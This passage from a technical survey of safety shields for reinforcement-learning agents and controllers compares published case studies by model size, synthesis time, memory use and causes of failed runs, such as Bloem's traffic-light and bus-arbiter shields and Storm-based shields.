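| 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

On 70 random navigation tasks, combining the prepared shields was almost always faster than computing a new one, and the advantage was largest on the finest grid. These shields have already ruled out many actions, so the loop that removes dead ends has fewer transitions to process and needs fewer passes.

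Updates can still take seconds, however, and the robot's model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so a two-second update lasts 20 steps. The robot can set its speed to 0 while it waits, but small disturbances in the model can still move it.

Limited sight creates the same dead-end problem as a limited horizon, because an obstacle may come into view too late to avoid. Corsi and colleagues solve this by treating everything outside the visible region as unsafe, so each shield must be able to keep the robot inside the currently visible region forever. After each step, the program computes a new shield for the new view. If the robot's position is safe under the new shield, the program switches to it. Otherwise it keeps the old shield, whose winning region serves as the known safe set. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action as long as the obstacles don't move. The drawback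 is that the robot sometimes got stuck in the simulations.

### Updating a shield when the probabilities change

Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts the outcomes of its actions during training. Every 1,000 episodes, a program uses these counts to estimate an interval for each probability and recomputes the whole shield with the model checker PRISM. By default, it uses the worst-case values in these intervals, as the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do, so the shield becomes less restrictive as more data narrow the intervals.

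Brorholt and colleagues say that updating the model and the shield takes more computation than any other part of the method, but they give no running times. The models have between 202 and 2,000 states, and a training run of 10,000 episodes needs only ten shield computations, so the total computing time is probably short. The program recomputes the shield from scratch each time, so there is no reason to expect updates to stay fast for large models.

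More frequent updates did not reliably make the agent safer. The table shows how often the final policy was unsafe in three of the five test environments. In "aircraft", the agent must keep its distance from another plane, and in "antlion", it must walk around a predator:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 1.9% |
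| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.2% |

An early update is based on few observations. The routes the agent has tried have narrow intervals and look safe, while untried ones have wide intervals and look dangerous. The shield can then restrict the agent to the first acceptable route it found, even if a safer one exists. In gravity, frequent updates prevented violations, but the average reward fell below zero.

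To keep collecting data, the agent ignores the shield in 5% of its training steps and picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When Brorholt and colleagues limited this exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in antlion and gravity. Some of the blocked actions were safe, but the agent could not try them and so could not collect the data that would have shown this.

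## How large the published case studies are and where synthesis stops

Published shields range from automata with three states to grids with millions of cells. The oldest protect hardware designs.

### The first hardware shields

Bloem and colleagues ran their 2015 tool on three sets of examples, using a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. One example is a set of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must turn red on a priority signal, and green may pass from one road to the other only after a step in which both are red. A three-state automaton captures these rules. The tool produced a shield in a fraction of a second, and the optimised circuit has 5 bits of memory and 41 logic gates. Without the third rule, the shield needs no memory and only three gates.

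The shield was tested on an existing traffic-light controller with two bugs added deliberately. One bug skipped the all-red step in a rare situation, and the other turned only the highway light red on a priority signal. The shield corrected each error by switching the lights on both roads to red for one step.

They also combined more and more rules for a bus arbiter. Here $k$ is the number of steps within which the shield can recover from a violation:

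| Rules | States | Inputs | Outputs | $k$ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 242 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 | 6 | – | over 3,600 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 | 7 | – | over 3,600 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 3 | 6 | – | over 3,600 |

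The game is far larger than the automaton, because the shield has to track sets of automaton states. With $r$ automaton states, the game has at most

$$\big((k+1)\cdot 2^r + 1\big)\cdot 4r$$

states. For $k = 2$ this is about 590,000 with 12 automaton states and 2.3 billion with 23. In each game state, the solver also has to consider every combination of inputs, design outputs and shield outputs. Three inputs and three outputs give $2^{3+3+3} = 512$ combinations, while three inputs and seven outputs give $2^{3+7+7} = 131{,}072$. This probably explains much of the gap between the two rule sets with 12 states.

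The remaining examples are ten common patterns of temporal-logic rules. The rule "$p$ must happen within 256 steps" has 259 automaton states, which would allow an enormous number of sets, but the tool needed only 33 seconds. The design can break this rule only at the deadline, when only one output would have been right, so the shield never has to track several possibilities. But for a rule that requires $p$ within a deadline and before another event $r$, raising the deadline from 12 to 14 and then 16 steps increased the time from 5.4 to 38 and then 377 seconds, and the circuit from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

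It later turned out that one of the three arbiter runs that timed out had been close to finishing. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) compares its tool, DCSynth, with published results for two older methods: the $k$-stabilising shields from 2015 and burst-error shields, which also handle repeated errors in quick succession.

| Rules | $k$-stabilising | Burst-error | DCSynth |
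|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3,993 s, 101 states | 473 s, 253 states | 1.3 s, 12 states |
| Arbiter 5, 6, 9, 10 (largest version) | 1,081 s, 4,648 states | 2,183 s, 9,174 states | 37 s, 316 states |
| $p$ before $r$, within 12 steps | 6.3 s, 753 states | 1,415 s, 27,338 states | 0.009 s, 14 states |

Judging by the arbiter runs that finished in both experiments, the computer used for the $k$-stabilising column was about 1.2 times as fast as the one used in 2015. The 2015 run would therefore have needed roughly 80 minutes, more than its 60-minute limit.

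DCSynth's large advantage is partly due to its solving a different task. Its shields in this comparison enforce the rules and change as few outputs as possible at each step, but with no limit on how long they may keep changing outputs after an error. DCSynth also minimises its automata aggressively. The processors differ in speed too, but not by a factor of a thousand.

### A few signals instead of the raw state

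Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method in five environments on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Environment | What the shield tracks | Rules | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | robot's cell, steps on a bomb | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
| 15 × 9 grid | cells of robot and opponent | no crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car, 480 × 480 pixels | sides with a wall closer than 60 pixels | no crashes | 2 s |
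| Water tank | water level, valve history | no overflow, no running dry, three seconds per valve setting | under 1 s |
| Seaquest (Atari) | depth, oxygen, divers on board | when to surface and when not to | – |

The larger grid took less time than the smaller one, so at this scale the times say little about how the method would grow.

The car and the Seaquest submarine have far more states than either grid. The car's position and heading are continuous. Rounding position to whole pixels and heading to multiples of 7.5 degrees, the most the car can turn in one step, still leaves 480 × 480 × 48, or about 11 million, combinations. The shield receives only a signal showing which of the car's four sides have a wall within 60 pixels, so it has at most 16 patterns to handle and doesn't track position or heading.

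This crude signal is enough because the car can turn tightly. At 3 pixels per step and full lock, it drives a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels. A car heading straight for a wall can therefore start turning 60 pixels away and stay about 37 pixels from it, measured from the car's centre. However, the signal is the same at 59 pixels as at 5, so the shield has to treat both distances as equally close.

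In Seaquest, the agent receives only the screen image. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which allows up to $2^{1024}$ states. The two rules require the submarine to surface before its oxygen runs out and forbid it to surface when it has enough oxygen but no divers on board. With 100 levels each of depth and oxygen, and one bit for whether there are any divers on board, 20,000 combinations would be enough for these rules. The program computes these signals from the emulator's internal state. The shield does not model the enemies the submarine must also avoid, and including them would make the game much larger.

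All the shielded agents followed the rules. In Seaquest, the shield didn't change the score. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. In the water tank task, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but found it sooner with one.

### The case studies side by side

The table gives the largest suitable result from each study. "Full" means safety forever in every environment the model allows, "bounded" means safety for a limited number of steps, and "sampled" means the program estimated the transitions by simulation. The memory column gives the computer's total memory because figures for actual use are rare. A dash marks a missing figure.

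| Year | Study | Method and tool | Size | Time | Memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Bloem and colleagues | explicit automata, then BDDs | 259 automaton states | 33 s | 8 GB | full |
| 2016 | Rungger and Zamani | grid with BDDs (SCOTS) | 91,000 cells | 513 s | – | full at decision times |
| 2018 | Alshiekh and colleagues | safety game | 602 game states | under 1 s | 16 GB | full |
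| 2019 | *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* | minimised automata (DCSynth) | 588 shield states | 6 s | 4 GB | full |
| 2019 | Zhu and colleagues | polynomial winning areas | 18 real variables | 618 s | – | full for the polynomial model |
| 2020 | Jansen and colleagues | value iteration (Storm) | 269,426 models of about a million states | 5.5 h | – | probabilistic, 10 steps |
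| 2020 | Könighofer and colleagues | online shielding (Storm) | Snake, up to 17 steps ahead | under 1 s per decision | 16 GB | probabilistic, bounded |
| 2021 | Pranger and colleagues | value iteration (Tempest) | 186,624 states | – | – | probabilistic, 14 steps |
| 2021 | ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | one game per block | 4 agents | under 2 min | 16 GB | full |
| 2021 | Giacobbe and Kroening | search in an emulator | up to 18 actions, 5 steps | – | – | bounded |
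| 2023 | Brorholt and colleagues | grid, simulated transitions | 7.0 million cells | 16–79 min | – | sampled |
| 2023 | Xiao and colleagues | merging shields | 12 agents | – | – | bounded |
| 2024 | Brorholt and colleagues | grid in new coordinates | 27,300 cells | 10 s | – | sampled |
| 2024 | Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling | promises in a fixed order | 9 controlled cars, 51,000 combinations each | 6.5 s | – | full if the local shields are exact |
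| 2025 | Brorholt and colleagues | grid (UPPAAL Coshy) | 1.43 million cells | 218 s | – | sampled |
| 2025 | Carr and colleagues | split by location (Storm) | 14,501 states per submodel | 9,601 s | 32 GB | full, but may leave no action |
| 2025 | Corsi and colleagues | one shield per obstacle | 59,000 cells | 19 min | – | full if obstacles stay still |
| 2026 | Heck and colleagues | shields with memory (Storm) | 87,000 states | under 1 s for the risks | – | probabilistic, whole run |
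| 2026 | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | probability intervals | 4,950 states | – | – | probabilistic, from samples |
| 2026 | Adalat and colleagues | contracts | 3 cars, 12,001 contracts tried | – | – | full |

The voltage converter is the largest single game in the table, with 7.0 million cells. For comparison, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling also solved a slightly larger game, the centralised one for three cars at most 50 metres apart. With the same speeds and whole-metre distances as before, it has roughly 10 million combinations and took 78 minutes to solve.

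These sizes are well below the "billions of states" that the best current methods can handle according to the overview in *Communications of the ACM*. Pac-Man has more than a billion states even without the dots, but Storm solved it in pieces of about a million states each. The overview's figure may refer to the size of whole environments like Pac-Man before they are reduced in this way.

The models in the 2026 papers are smaller than several from 2020 to 2025. These papers mostly test stronger guarantees or better use of reward, and small models are enough for that.

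### What the sizes measure

The rows can't be meaningfully ranked by size because their units differ. The largest hard-disk driver in the solver comparison has 326 Boolean variables, which allow about $10^{98}$ states, but how many of these can occur depends on the encoding. For example, if each variable marked one of 326 program steps and exactly one was set at a time, only 326 states would be reachable. The converter's 7.0 million cells can be encoded in 23 bits, fewer than the 28 to 76 of the bus arbiters in the solver comparison.

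The number of states in a finished shield is another measure of size. For the rule with $p$ and $r$ above, it is 14, 753 or 27,338, depending on the method and the kind of shield. A shield may be small only because the tool merged equivalent states at the end.

The number of cells depends on the choice of coordinates, as the bouncing ball showed, and the number of agents is an equally ambiguous measure of size. Shields for ten cars are easy to compute if each shield covers one follower, but a centralised solver already has difficulty with three cars.

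Under partial observability, a smaller model can be harder to solve than a larger one. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, the undivided method solved an "Evade" world with 10,368 states in 25 minutes but failed on an "Obstacle" world with 401 states. In "Obstacle", the agent observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. All ordinary cells therefore look alike, and the solver has to consider a huge number of sets of possible positions. In "Evade", the agent sees its surroundings and can also scan the whole grid, which rules out most positions.

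Reported times are also hard to compare because they come from different processors, and some leave out time-consuming preparation, such as building a contract library. The time limit that defines a timeout varies too. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) stops each run after 60 seconds, while Carr and colleagues stop theirs after 100,000 seconds.

### Where explicit enumeration ends

Memory gives a more uniform yardstick, at least for tools that list states one by one. TempestPy, the library by Pranger and Könighofer, stores a risk for every pair of state and action. At 8 bytes per number, $10^9$ pairs fill 8 GB. Applied to the robots on the 9 × 9 grid, with four moves each, this gives:

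| Robots | Position–action pairs | Risks at 8 bytes | Masks at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 million | 272 MB | 4 MB |
| 4 | 11 billion | 88 GB | 1.4 GB |
| 5 | 3.6 trillion | 29 TB | 446 GB |

The three-robot case fits on any laptop, but the four-robot case needs a server. The five-robot case is too large for an ordinary machine even if the tool keeps only the masks.

Storing the model takes more memory than storing the result. If each state-action pair has three possible next states, and each transition takes 16 bytes for a probability and the number of the next state, the transitions add 48 bytes to the 8 for the risk. At 56 bytes per pair, 8 GB holds about 143 million pairs, or 29 million states with five actions each, and 32 GB holds about 114 million states. PRISM-games handled at most about 6 million states on a 32 GB machine, roughly a twentieth of that. Overhead plausibly explains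 some of the difference, since a tool also has to store each state's variable values, a way to look states up and working copies of the numbers.

Explicit enumeration reaches its limit somewhere between $10^7$ and $10^9$ states on ordinary hardware, depending on the number of actions and successors. Doubling the memory only doubles the number of state-action pairs that fit, which is far too little to add one more robot to the model.

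### Failed runs, sorted by cause

| Stage | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | "Evade", size 16, undivided | model still incomplete after 100,000 s |
| | Buffer controller of Filiot and colleagues, undivided | existing tools could not build the automaton |
| | Games from differential equations, 2018 competition | some took over 20 minutes to translate, and the organisers left out the whole set |
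| Computing transitions | Three cars up to 200 m apart, centralised | under 3% done after 12 hours |
| | Bouncing ball with JuliaReach | 41 hours for the run that found a shield |
| Solving the game | "Obstacle", 401 states, undivided | no result after 100,000 s |
| | Multipliers of size 12 and above, BDDs, 2014 competition | none solved within 5,000 s |
| | 30-bit counters, plain BDD loop | about half a billion passes needed, no result |
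| No shield to find | Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, masks without promises | specification impossible to enforce |
| | Cruise control with 190,000 cells | grid too coarse |

The three-car run's place in the second group is inferred. A program can report what share of the cells it has processed, but the number of passes the solving loop will need can't be known in advance, so a figure such as 3% suggests that the run was still computing transitions. The run also shows that extrapolating from smaller cases is risky. Going from 50 to 200 metres multiplies the number of combinations by about 16, but the time would have grown more than 300-fold if the run had continued at a steady pace.

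Other failures are harder to trace to one stage. Either the explicit steps or the BDD steps of the 2015 tool could have caused its three timeouts. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) describes a later tool with the same two stages, tested on maps of up to 31 waypoints. More than one stage could also explain why the centralised shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed with more than two agents.

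None of these runs failed only because the finished shield was too large to store. Explicit tools need more memory for the model than for the masks, so they usually run out of memory before the shield's size becomes a problem. Storage matters mainly after synthesis, when the shield has to fit on a small embedded processor.

Whether time or memory runs out first depends on the method. Storm's sparse engine ran out of memory on 16 of 96 benchmarks and out of time on only 3. Each pass of value iteration is quick once the model fits in memory, so the model's size is the tighter limit. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, no run exhausted its memory before the 60-second time limit. Two optimised algorithms were much faster than the basic one, and the iterative version did best when it could discard many initial states early. The counter games are the extreme case of time being the tighter limit,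 because their diagrams are tiny but they need an enormous number of passes.

Synthesis can also fail for reasons other than size. Pranger and colleagues got an error when they gave PRISM-games a warehouse controller that optimises a long-run average. PRISM-games accepts such goals only for games with a particular structure, which many synthesis models lack, and this may have caused the error.

If no shield exists, a faster solver can only establish that sooner. Contracts solved this problem in Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, but Adalat and colleagues' program searched only contracts built from formulas of depth two or less, so a suitable contract may exist even when such a search finds none.
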